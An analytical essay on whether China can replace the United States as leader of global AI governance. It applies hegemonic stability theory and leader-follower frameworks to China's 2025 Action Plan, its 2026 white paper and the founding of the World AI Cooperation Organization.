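# Whether China can take over leadership of global AI governance from the United States

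## What leading AI governance would require of China

AI governance is the laws, technical standards, agreements and institutions through which governments try to steer how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is national law. The international part is young and is mostly statements of principle, summits, standards committees and a handful of new bodies. The United States led much of the early international work but has since turned away from several of the forums it worked through. China has become more active. It published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to found its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai.

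To lead global AI governance, China would have to get other states to accept, and keep to, rules or standards that it proposes. Building excellent models and selling them worldwide would not be enough by itself.

For about three decades, Chinese leaders avoided seeking international leadership. *Shaping AI's Future* (Cheng and Zeng, 2022) traces how this changed. Deng Xiaoping, who took power in the late 1970s, told officials to keep a low profile and never claim leadership, so that China could concentrate on its own growth and avoid a contest with the United States. His two successors largely kept to this policy, and foreign critics called China a free-rider. The 2008 financial crisis started a debate inside China about whether the policy was still useful, and under Xi Jinping, from 2012, "striving for achievement" replaced it. AI suited the new policy because nobody had yet written the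 rules for it, whereas China had found it hard to change the decades-old practices of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Cheng and Zeng still concluded that geopolitics and the liberal values behind most early AI governance initiatives left China little room to lead. That conclusion predates much of the American retreat, so it needs to be checked again.

### Why one strong state might be necessary

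The classic argument for having a leader comes from the economist Charles Kindleberger. In his 1973 book on the Great Depression, he argued that the slump was so deep because no country acted as a stabiliser. A stabiliser had to keep its market open to goods that other countries could not sell elsewhere, lend abroad when private lending dried up, and supply cash to banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914, but by 1929, in Kindleberger's words, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't" (quoted in Eichengreen and DeLong, *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*).

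Political scientists built this into hegemonic stability theory, in which a hegemon is a state with a clear predominance of power. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) sets out the reasoning. Every country gains from a stable world economy whether or not it helps to maintain one. A small or medium-sized country knows that its contribution will hardly change the result, so it is tempted to leave the effort to others. If every country does this, there is too little stability. A very large state, however, can secure stability through its own effort, and its share of the benefit is big enough to justify that effort. It therefore contributes more than its share, and the other countries follow its lead.

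Webb and Krasner also describe a harder version of the theory, developed by Robert Gilpin and Krasner himself, in which states care about who gains more as well as whether they gain. A powerful state will restrict an arrangement that makes everyone richer if the arrangement makes a rival strong enough to threaten it. This concern is greater between two close competitors than for a dominant state. The harder version seems to fit AI better, since Washington and Beijing both treat the technology as a source of military and economic strength.

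The theory's record is mixed. Its founders expected American decline to close off trade and cause instability. Webb and Krasner found that the American share of the output of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies, fell from 57.7 per cent in 1953 to 40.4 per cent in 1970, then held roughly steady. Oil prices and exchange rates were unstable, but world trade kept growing faster than output and the system did not collapse, so an order can evidently survive some loss of its leader's advantage.

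### Public goods, club goods and who has a reason to follow

Economists call this kind of stability a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) defines the term by two properties: one country's use of the good does not reduce what is left for others, and nobody can exclude a country from it. A stable climate is an example. A club good, such as a satellite network, can also serve many users at once, but its owners can exclude outsiders.

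A low risk of cross-border catastrophe from advanced AI is a public good because every country benefits, including those that spent nothing on reducing the risk. Blomquist and colleagues expect too little of this good to be provided, for the reason Kindleberger gave about the 1930s. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, and a government can wait for other governments to act. The paper adds that some safety work also advances capabilities, a difficulty peculiar to AI, so a state that shares such work freely may give a rival something of military use.

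Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, provides a club good: security of supply and common standards that members can enjoy together and withhold from others. The chips are private goods, since two buyers cannot both have the same one. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes an American supply-chain policy that runs from mineral extraction and chipmaking to computing infrastructure and governance standards, with a membership that appears to reflect what each country can contribute.

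Clubs are the normal form of international cooperation. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, observed that international arrangements rarely supply public goods in the strict sense. Only members of the IMF can borrow from it, for example, and only members of the International Energy Agency can draw on its emergency oil-sharing scheme. A pure public good gives states no reason to join anything. If a Chinese company releases a model that anyone may download, a government can use it and ignore every Chinese proposal on governance. Reserving benefits for members would encourage states to sign up, but it would also make the leader look less generous.

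### Being ahead and having followers

Kindleberger's theory concentrates on the leader. In *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, Fang and Zhang (2025) focus on the other countries, starting from a puzzle about Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Its equipment for 5G mobile networks performed well for its price, but the United States banned it and many other countries followed, including Britain, Australia and Canada, by restricting or excluding the company. If technological leadership meant having a strong product, this should not have happened. Fang and Zhang ask whether the leader was China, which made the technology, or the United States, which got others to refuse it.

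Their answer rests on two distinctions, the first of which is between leading and being ahead. Usain Bolt was the fastest sprinter in the world for about a decade, but no rival sprinter regarded him as a leader. Sebastian Coe, an Olympic champion runner, became a leader only later, when he ran the sport's governing body and changed its rules. In industry, Germany dominated chemicals in the nineteenth century with a method that relied on highly trained chemists and did not spread easily to other countries. The United States turned chemical engineering into a discipline and so came to lead the sector.

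The second distinction separates following from imitating and buying. Japanese carmakers studied Ford's assembly line and imported American machinery to overtake American firms, which they did. A customer can likewise buy a product without accepting the seller's vision. Fang and Zhang class being ahead, imitating and buying as forms of market competition, in which alignments shift with price and quality. Leading and following, by contrast, form a lasting relationship in which the leader supplies standards, infrastructure and a stable market, and the follower accepts the leader's direction. Both expect to gain, although their power is unequal.

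Three things determine whether such a relationship forms. The first is the would-be leader's technical ability and will to lead, including whether it guards its inventions or opens them up so that its standards spread. The second is how potential followers weigh technology and price against politics and security. The third is the technology itself. AI moves fast and open-source tools are widely available, so any lead erodes quickly and smaller states have more partners to choose from. Huawei failed on the second because Western governments' fear of surveillance by the Chinese state outweighed the appeal of its prices.

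Fang and Zhang apply the scheme to American and Chinese policy documents from 2016 to 2025. They find that the United States led through open software tools, work with allies and ethical principles, above all the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which more than 50 countries adopted. Its followers are mainly democratic allies. In their account, China leads through infrastructure, finance and technical standards, and appeals mostly to developing countries. It does this mainly through the Digital Silk Road, a programme of digital projects abroad that it began in 2015. They conclude, without naming a winner, that the outcome will depend on which of the two can attract and keep followers. They say the European Union is ahead in regulating AI but does not lead, because it has few followers outside its borders.

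The paper's framework is more convincing than some of its application. It cites Serbia as a country that China attracts, but its evidence is that Serbia took Huawei's surveillance and smart-city systems on good financial terms, which is a purchase by the paper's own definition. Its better evidence is that China had signed more than 90 agreements on technical standards with 52 countries by 2019, although a signed agreement does not show that anyone applied the standard. The paper's description of the United States as a builder of multilateral frameworks fits the years before 2025 better than the years since. Fang works at Beijing Language and Culture University and Zhang at Tsinghua University, and China's National Social Science Fund paid for the research. These ties are a reason to treat phrases such as China's "principle of mutual benefit" with care, though the paper is, if anything, more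 favorable to Washington.

### Four tests

To lead AI governance, China would need the means and the will, and other states would have to follow it and trust it enough to keep following. The first two requirements come from Kindleberger's account of 1929, in which Britain lacked the means to lead and the United States lacked the will. The other two come from the Huawei case.

Material capacity means the models, chips, computing power, money and market that let a state supply or withhold what others want. Early writers on hegemony used general measures, such as the size of a state's economy and its share of world trade, investment and monetary reserves. For AI, the relevant measures would be how good Chinese models are, how many advanced chips China can spare for others after meeting its own needs, and how much foreign firms depend on Chinese customers. China's surplus of chips matters more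 than its total supply. Webb and Krasner found that the United States in the 1980s had by far the largest economy but had lost ground in particular fields, so strength in one layer of AI should not be taken as evidence of strength in all of them.

A leader has to be willing to contribute more than its share and to accept limits on itself so that an arrangement works for others. Training courses for foreign officials cost relatively little and may win customers, so accepting limits is better evidence of this willingness. Much of the work of making AI safe falls to the few states whose companies build the most capable systems, and a leader that wrote rules only for other people's use of AI would leave out this harder part.

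A follower is a state that accepts the leader's rules or institutions. Signing an agreement is weak evidence of this because it requires little of a government. A government gives stronger evidence when it rewrites a law, pays into a common budget or votes against its earlier position. The alternatives it had also matter. Keohane warned that weak states join arrangements under constraint, and that their consent is poor evidence of equality or contentment. A government that joins a Chinese body because it has no other source of computing power may leave when it finds one. Choosing a Chinese offer over an American one is stronger evidence that a government is following China.

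Credibility is other states' belief that the leader will keep its promises and not misuse its position. States always judge it partly by comparison, so China can gain from American mistakes. *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin Global, describes how Singapore, a trusted American partner, received a letter by August 2026 telling it to choose between American and Chinese AI, after it had already signed up on other terms. An episode like that lowers trust in Washington but does not by itself raise trust in Beijing, and a government that has learned to fear dependence may want to rely less on other countries in general.

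| Test | Evidence for China | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Material capacity | Chinese firms supply competitive models, chips and computing power abroad while meeting demand at home | Shortages at home limit exports, or foreign users of Chinese models still need American hardware |
| Willingness to bear costs | Beijing funds programmes from which no Chinese firm profits, or accepts outside checks on its own developers | Aid comes tied to Chinese equipment, and the rules leave Chinese developers untouched |
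| Followers | States with other options write Chinese-proposed rules into law and pay for joint institutions | States buy or download Chinese products and sign declarations, but change nothing |
| Credibility | Governments admit Chinese systems to sensitive networks, and supply continues through political disputes | Governments ban Chinese systems, or Beijing cuts off access to punish a partner |

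Having followers matters most of the four tests because it comes closest to what leadership is. The other three mostly help explain why followers come and whether they will stay if they get a better offer or a crisis occurs.

### Cooperation without a single leader

This could still overstate the need for a single leader. Keohane argued that a few strong states can do a hegemon's work together if they share important interests, deal with one another repeatedly and can monitor one another. Cheating then brings retaliation, so even selfish governments have a reason to keep their word. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, went further. He argued that the theory holds only if the good is truly public and states cannot act collectively, and his simple formal models showed that a hegemon's decline can leave states better off as a group and divide the gains more fairly.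 Hausken and Plumper (1997), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, likewise used game theory to show how several leaders may jointly provide public goods. The objection is sound, so governance need not fail if China does not replace the United States. But Keohane also held that international arrangements are easier to maintain than to create. The trading system of the 1970s could rely on institutions that American power had already built. AI has few such institutions, so it is still at the stage where a strong sponsor helps most.

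### Four possible outcomes

In the first outcome, China replaces the United States as leader, and most governments, including some American allies, treat Chinese proposals as the starting point for their own rules. China would have to do well on all four tests, and the Huawei case suggests that credibility among rich democracies would be the hardest.

In the second, China would lead a bloc, with a stable group of states accepting its rules while another group stayed with Washington. The American order after 1945 is a precedent, since it covered only the capitalist world, and it shows that a bloc's leader may have to make concessions. Webb and Krasner recall that the United States let western Europe and Japan depart from open trade to keep them within its sphere. A bloc also needs countries that are willing to choose a side, and many are not. Fang and Zhang describe how Singapore drew on American-led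 ethical principles and bought Chinese surveillance technology. Caixin Global doubts that Singapore could ban Chinese models even if it tried, because software crosses borders too easily. The European Union released a package of laws on technological sovereignty in June 2026 and joined Pax Silica the same month.

The two powers might instead share leadership, either by agreeing on common rules or by each taking charge of different subjects. It helps that few states are at the frontier of AI, since Keohane's mechanism works best among a few players. Mutual monitoring is the weak point of such an arrangement. Blomquist and colleagues note that a great power may also supply some safety on its own, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve its interests, but that powers acting separately can still push each other into a race.

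The last possibility is that nobody leads. Kindleberger's list of bad futures for the world economy included two powers competing for leadership, one being unable to lead while the other was unwilling, and each keeping a veto without offering a programme of its own. Any of these could happen in AI even if countries kept holding summits and signing agreements. The result might look much like a world of two blocs, each with its own institutions and members, except that membership would not change what members did.

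China might lead on some subjects and not others. It could lead in training and equipping developing countries, for example, while nobody leads on frontier risk, the danger that the most capable AI systems will cause severe harm by aiding biological attacks or escaping human control.

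## The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

The Action Plan that China released in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 is its fullest list of what it wants from other countries on AI. The plan has six principles and thirteen points, and it grew out of China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later China's ambassador sent the text to the UN Secretary-General with a covering letter, published by the United Nations as *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). This made the text available to other member states, but they did not vote on it.

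### From the Initiative to the plan

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published in English by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mostly listed what China supported and opposed. It said that countries supplying AI products abroad should respect the recipients' sovereignty, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. All countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, as well as "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It named no country, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier. On safety, China wanted testing based on the level of risk and wanted developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also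 asked major powers to be careful with military AI and supported UN talks on a new international institution.

The Action Plan added practical subjects, such as computing power, training data, electricity and water use, and AI in public services. It also proposed more specific forms of cooperation, including joint laboratories and platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments.

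The plan omits some of the Initiative's sharper language. It has no passage on military AI and no sentence against exclusive groups or coercive measures, and it leaves out the Initiative's mention of democracy and freedom as common values of humanity. It also omits the sentence on human control, and its nearest equivalent is the principle of "ensuring safety and controllability". The call for a UN institution is missing too, though China proposed WAICO separately on the same day. Dropping the complaints about Washington probably made the plan easier for other governments to welcome, but the loss of the sentence on human control made it weaker on frontier risk than the Initiative it was meant to build on.

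### What the thirteen points contain

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published in full by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists six principles: AI for good and in the service of humanity, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. It does not define or rank them.

The official English version also describes AI as "an international public good", although chips and closed models do not meet the economists' definition. The Chinese wording may be weaker. In the newsletter Sinocism's translation, AI "can also serve as" such a good, which presents this as an aim rather than a fact.

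The plan gives the most space to infrastructure, data and the spread of AI through the economy. China wants faster construction of clean power, networks and data centres, and a unified system of standards for computing power. It wants AI in factories, farms, hospitals and schools, with public bodies taking the lead and regularly assessing the safety of the systems they use. Countries would explore a global data-sharing platform and jointly build high-quality datasets, while protecting privacy and the "lawful, orderly and free flow of data". The plan does not explain how to reconcile free flow with the restrictions that many governments, including China's, place on data leaving the country. Countries would also agree on standards for the energy and water that AI consumes.

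The Action Plan calls for open-source cooperation through cross-border developer communities, shared technical documentation and safety guidelines for open-source projects. It limits the exchange to "non-sensitive technology resources" and leaves each state to decide what is sensitive. A government could therefore support this part of the plan and still withhold its best models.

The plan relies on the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission for technical standards. This is a conservative choice, because China would be working through bodies in which Western governments and companies already sit. The plan also gives industry a large role in writing standards for security and ethics.

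Point 10 is the only one of the plan's thirteen points that is mainly about safety, though the preamble also refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges". The point begins with the need to "conduct timely risk assessment of AI and propose targeted prevention and response measures". Countries would sort AI systems into categories and tiers, build a system for testing them, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. They would also make AI services traceable to prevent misuse, and spend more on research into safety and interpretability (understanding why a model produces the output it does). The aim is to create a "widely recognized safety governance framework".

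These are sensible topics for a policy on frontier risk, but the plan gives little detail on them. Point 10 does not mention biological weapons, AI-enabled cyber attacks or loss of human control. It sets no level of danger at which a developer would have to stop, and it does not specify who would do the testing or see the results. Only point 12, which concerns help for poorer countries, singles out "leading countries in AI" for special effort. The few states whose companies build the most capable systems have no additional duty to restrain them.

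Besides the laboratories and recognition platforms, Point 12, on capacity-building, suggests training programmes, shared datasets and events that match suppliers with customers. Point 4 adds help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI" in line with national conditions.

Point 11 commits its supporters to "take the U.N. as the main channel" for digital governance, in a system that should rest on "complying with international law and respecting for national sovereignty and developmental differences". The plan supports two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The last point gives companies, think tanks and researchers a place in discussions, but point 11's wording on sovereignty and differences leaves each government free to decide which rules suit it.

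### Legal weight

The plan is not legally binding. The Foreign Ministry attributes it to WAIC and the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance held alongside it, and a conference cannot make law. Digital Policy Alert, an independent tracker of technology regulation, lists the plan as an announcement by China's central government with the status "under deliberation" in *Government announced Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

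Chinese commentators have described the plan as a joint work. Liang (2025), in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua, refers to a joint release with "international partners". Liu (2025), in *A new paradigm*, credits the plan to China and "global partners". Neither names a partner, and the plan has no signatures or list of sponsors. China's science minister chaired the High-Level Meeting, and representatives of more than 40 countries and international organisations joined the discussions, according to *Global Solidarity in the AI Era*, a report from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Their participation does not show that they adopted the plan. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman was more candid about its origin, calling it a reflection of "China's wisdom and contribution" in remarks that Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC, carried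 in *Toward a Shared Future*.

The plan is also worded as a proposal. Its usual verbs are "encourage", "support" and, most often, "need to". It has no budget, secretariat, or procedure for reporting progress or checking compliance. The only year in its thirteen points is 2030, which appears in the name of an existing UN development programme. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*, which compares the plan with the US AI Action Plan released three days before it, notes that the Chinese text avoids mentioning the United States or any other country. Since the text does not name China either, it contains no specific promises by Beijing.

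The Action Plan's lack of legal force would matter less if governments besides China's had formally adopted it, but there is no sign that any have. The OECD's AI principles are not legally binding either, but dozens of governments have adopted them, and critics can hold those governments to that commitment.

### A development agenda or a cover for state control

Supporters of the plan point out that many countries have too few data centres, cannot afford the best systems and use languages that the leading models handle badly. Liu argues that earlier governance efforts focused on the technology, whereas China puts development first. On this view, joint laboratories, recognised safety assessments and training belong together, because a country needs research, standards and skilled people before it can use AI on its own terms.

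Wu (2025) gives the argument an economic basis in *From innovation to deployment*. Widespread use of AI generates data and practical experience, which improve the technology and encourage more use. China followed this route at home, first with the internet and then with AI. A country that will never build a frontier model could still benefit from the same cycle. Wu expects the offer to attract developing countries and perhaps European cities that want affordable systems.

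Liang's case is more political. Liang describes existing international agreement on AI as fragile, "weakly binding" and uneven in practice, and says the Action Plan turns shared values into action. As evidence of the plan's cooperative spirit, Liang counts 20 uses of the word "global" and 21 of "cooperation" and "exchange", and contrasts this with Washington's emphasis on export controls. The tone does differ, but word counts are not evidence of a commitment, and the Action Plan is no more binding than the agreements Liang finds too weak.

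Basu (2026) gives the most critical reading in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Basu argues that Beijing sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants international norms to match. Exports of Chinese networks and models give Beijing influence over how other countries run their technology. A Chinese language model, for instance, might censor material about the right to protest wherever a customer installed it. Beijing's diplomacy at the UN also makes a state-centred approach respectable.

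The text partly supports Basu. Sovereignty appears both as a principle and in point 11, while the term "human rights" does not appear. But nothing in the plan would require a government to censor anyone or to buy Chinese equipment. Basu also accepts that the worldwide spread of internet controls mainly reflects domestic politics and is not simply a copy of China's model. A narrower and seemingly better-founded criticism is that the plan would give outsiders few grounds for objecting to how an authoritarian government used AI, even though it would not make a democracy more authoritarian.

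Observers disagree less about the plan's lack of substance. Wu, who works at Fudan University in Shanghai and is broadly sympathetic, calls its promises of inclusion "state-centric" and lacking in "operational substance". The text has no mechanism for sharing technology fairly or for making data arrangements reciprocal. Its promises on green computing are hard to test without published carbon accounts or independent checks. Just Security similarly concluded that neither power's plan has a credible mechanism for bridging their differences.

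### The first year

The most detailed account of what followed is Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a review by a team at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. China launched a governance centre with almost the same name at the July 2025 conference, so the reviewers probably belong to the programme they were reviewing. They also count developments that the plan could not have caused, including an AI model for power grids that China's state grid company released in December 2024 and a statement on AI by the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies, who met three weeks before the plan appeared.

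The clearest practical result is Mazu, an early-warning system for dangerous weather that China presented at the same conference. By April 2026, Yao reports, China's weather service had deployed it in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, supported cloud-based versions in more than 40, and supplied data products to 153 countries and regions. The first figure is the best measure of full installation, since the other two cover much lighter forms of help. Even so, Mazu meets a real need. *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited it as a project with near-term benefits. Mazu shows that China can provide a useful service, but not that other states accept Chinese rules for AI.

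Much of the rest came from companies. By February 2026, the Chinese technology group Alibaba had released more than 400 Qwen models for anyone to use. Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on one of them, replacing an American base model, and a team in Uganda used another for a system that covers 31 local languages. Tencent, another Chinese technology group, announced an investment of more than $150 million in cloud services in Saudi Arabia. The releases and the investment fit the plan's points on open source and infrastructure, but the companies had commercial reasons to make them even without the plan.

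China's work on standards was closer to governance. A Chinese government research academy led the writing of several ITU standards, including ones on AI platforms and code generation. At the UN, the scientific panel now has 40 members, and the Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. China supported both bodies, but the General Assembly created them, so they are achievements of all its members.

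The plan produced the fewest results on safety. Ministers from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed to promote the launch of an AI safety network, which would cover model risks, deepfakes and emergency responses. China and African countries agreed to communicate more about AI risks. Recognising other countries' safety assessments was among the plan's most concrete proposals, but Yao's chapter on China's own record describes no working arrangement for it. Yao concedes that some platforms and projects have yet to prove effective in operation.

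Two months before the Action Plan's first anniversary, Basu found that developing countries used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars but had not explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic push. The signing of the WAICO agreement in July 2026 made part of that finding out of date, but it did not make the Action Plan's thirteen points binding.

China marked the anniversary with two more plans. The National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning body, and other departments issued one on cooperation and development. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists its eight areas of work. The plan adds some detail, such as the cross-border "data spaces" for selected industries described in Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026), but its safety section repeats the 2025 language about open platforms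 for sharing best practices. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) interprets the plan as WAICO's to-do list, although the plan does not name the organisation.

The other plan deals with AI ethics. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) says countries would act under it "in light of their national conditions". China's industry ministry undertook to promote the plan with international organisations. Naming departments responsible for follow-up is an improvement on 2025, but compliance remains voluntary.

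### The white paper of June 2026

A month before those plans appeared, the Chinese government placed its AI proposals within a wider programme for reforming the international order. The State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper of 17 June, covers many subjects, including security, trade, climate and health. Its main passage on AI, two paragraphs long, restates the 2023 Initiative, the Action Plan, the WAICO proposal and China's training efforts, and again gives the UN the central role. Elsewhere the paper refers to a "red line of security and ethics" in AI governance without saying where the line is. On military AI, it says that weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, a point that the Action Plan had left out and that goes further than the Initiative.

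The paper also rejects "hegemonic stability theory" by name, as one of several Western doctrines that it blames for disunity and injustice. China therefore disputes that the world needs one dominant state to provide order. That position is fair, and Keohane and Snidal reached a partly similar one through different arguments. But somebody must still pay for common institutions and accept common limits.

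The paper gives figures for funding in other fields. China has put 1.5 billion yuan into a biodiversity fund, promised UN Women a further $10 million and raised its main development fund to $4 billion. The passage on AI contains no figure. *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, found no major new financial commitments in the document. It suggests that Beijing may be seeking influence over the principles of world order without taking on the costs that the United States bore after 1945. China does pay more than a fifth of the UN's regular budget, but members owe those contributions under a common formula, so they are poor evidence that China would pay more than its share for AI governance.

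China has succeeded in setting an agenda. Help for developing countries, equal rights to AI and a central role for the UN recur in statements by regional groups that include China. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the 2026 conference. Getting governments to discuss these subjects is a form of influence, and the United States had done little to compete for it.

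The Action Plan does not bind anyone, including China. A government could endorse all thirteen points without changing anything it does, so even many endorsements would be weak evidence that China has followers. This is partly because the plan's principles include respect for sovereignty and national differences, which makes it easy to accept but hard to turn into a rule that a government would have to keep when it no longer wanted to.

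## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the countries that joined it

Unlike the Action Plan, WAICO has members. It is based on an international agreement that governments sign and then approve at home, so it is the best test so far of whether other countries will follow China. In November 2026 the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members. China and Russia had approved the agreement by then, but the organisation does not appear to have started work.

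### From a speech to a signed agreement

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at WAIC on 26 July 2025, the day China released the Action Plan. Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China had not disclosed the charter's details, so other governments had few terms to accept or refuse.

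Xi Jinping promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization at the November 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, in Gyeongju, South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) includes his 1 November appearance there in its account of the preparations. China's international state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), reported that the Chinese government announced it was speeding up the preparations at the 17 June 2026 press conference for its white paper on global governance.

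No country formally announced that it would join until the signing itself, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters. The 29 governments must have held talks before signing the same text on the same day, so some of them had probably decided to join well before July. Their year of public silence may therefore not have been a sign of reluctance.

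The ceremony took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signers varied in rank. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, and a senior official from the Russian president's office. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi announced the new organisation at WAIC the next day and called it an answer to "the call of the Global South".

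UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. In a speech the next day, he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and argued that every nation needs a seat at the table. His presence helped China by making the organisation look like a complement to the UN. However, WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), and his attendance did not mean that the UN's members endorsed it, since they never voted on it. Guterres also called for mutually recognised governance standards on model testing, risk identification and legal liability. China has not announced any work for WAICO that goes that far.

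### What the members agreed to

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation on AI and global AI governance, and to keep the technology's development "beneficial, safe and fair". The agreement also refers to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy.

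The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) gives a more practical list of WAICO's main functions: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems interoperable (able to work with one another) and supporting open-source development. It also includes wider access to AI technology and services among WAICO's objectives. The RCC is a grouping of communications authorities from post-Soviet states, six of which signed. WAICO could affect governance most through standards. If members agreed on common technical requirements and wrote them into their purchasing rules, companies would have to meet them, which would favour Chinese companies if the requirements resembled their products. But the ITU and other established standards bodies already do this work with many more countries, and the Action Plan told governments to use them. China has not explained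 how WAICO would divide the work with them.

Four days after the signing, Chinese state television described three lines of work for WAICO (CCTV News, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, 2026). The first is building capacity through training, joint research, and exchanges on policy and technology. The second is matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging members to spread AI through their economies and build open-source projects together. The third is supporting the UN's role and helping carry out the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. Only the third is mainly about governance, and it relies on commitments that governments had already made elsewhere.

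According to the same report, joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. This assurance probably explains much of WAICO's appeal, since a government can sign without giving up American chips or changing its laws. It also makes membership weaker evidence that a country is following China's lead.

The organs are a Council and a Secretariat, according to India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer that its publisher prepared with AI assistance. CCTV News adds that the agreement has provisions on decision-making and membership. But the official Chinese accounts of the signing and ratification leave out the terms that would show how much power China has:

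- how the Council votes, and whether any member has a veto
- what share of the budget each member pays
- how many countries must ratify before the agreement takes effect
- whether any of the organisation's decisions bind its members

The missing voting rule matters most. CCTV News mentions "sovereign equality" and consultation, which would fit either one vote per country or decisions by consensus. With one vote each, smaller members could in principle outvote China, while consensus would let China block anything it disliked. The budget could matter as much as the voting rule. If Beijing pays for nearly everything, the Secretariat will find it hard to pursue work that Beijing opposes, however the Council votes. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of expert comments from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Slovakia,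 CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová observed in August 2026 that little was known about how WAICO would function or who would fund it.

### From signature to ratification

A government that signs a treaty requiring ratification does not yet have to carry it out. Under the general law of treaties, it must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it decides whether to ratify. Xinhua's headline about mankind having created an organisation was therefore premature. CCTV News more carefully described the agreement as a foundation for WAICO's formal establishment.

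China ratified the agreement establishing the organisation on 6 November 2026, when the Standing Committee of its legislature adopted the one-sentence decision that appears in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first country to ratify. He presented this as proof of China's commitment to preparing the organisation, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). Guo also promised to move the organisation towards actual operation, so it was evidently not running yet. China does not appear to have announced a head of the Secretariat, a first Council meeting or a budget by early December.

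Russia followed within two weeks. Its government published a decision to accept the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. This suggests that China keeps the official record of which states have accepted. Russia's acceptance is stronger evidence of commitment than a signature, but weaker evidence than ratification by Indonesia or Brazil would be. Western sanctions have cut Russia off from most advanced chips and many technology suppliers, so it had little to lose by joining and few other partners to choose from.

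### The signatories

The 29 original signatories include China. Sputnik counts them as Russia, China and 27 others. TNW, citing Reuters, lists six named countries from Europe and Latin America, ten from Africa and twelve from Asia, which together with China also make 29.

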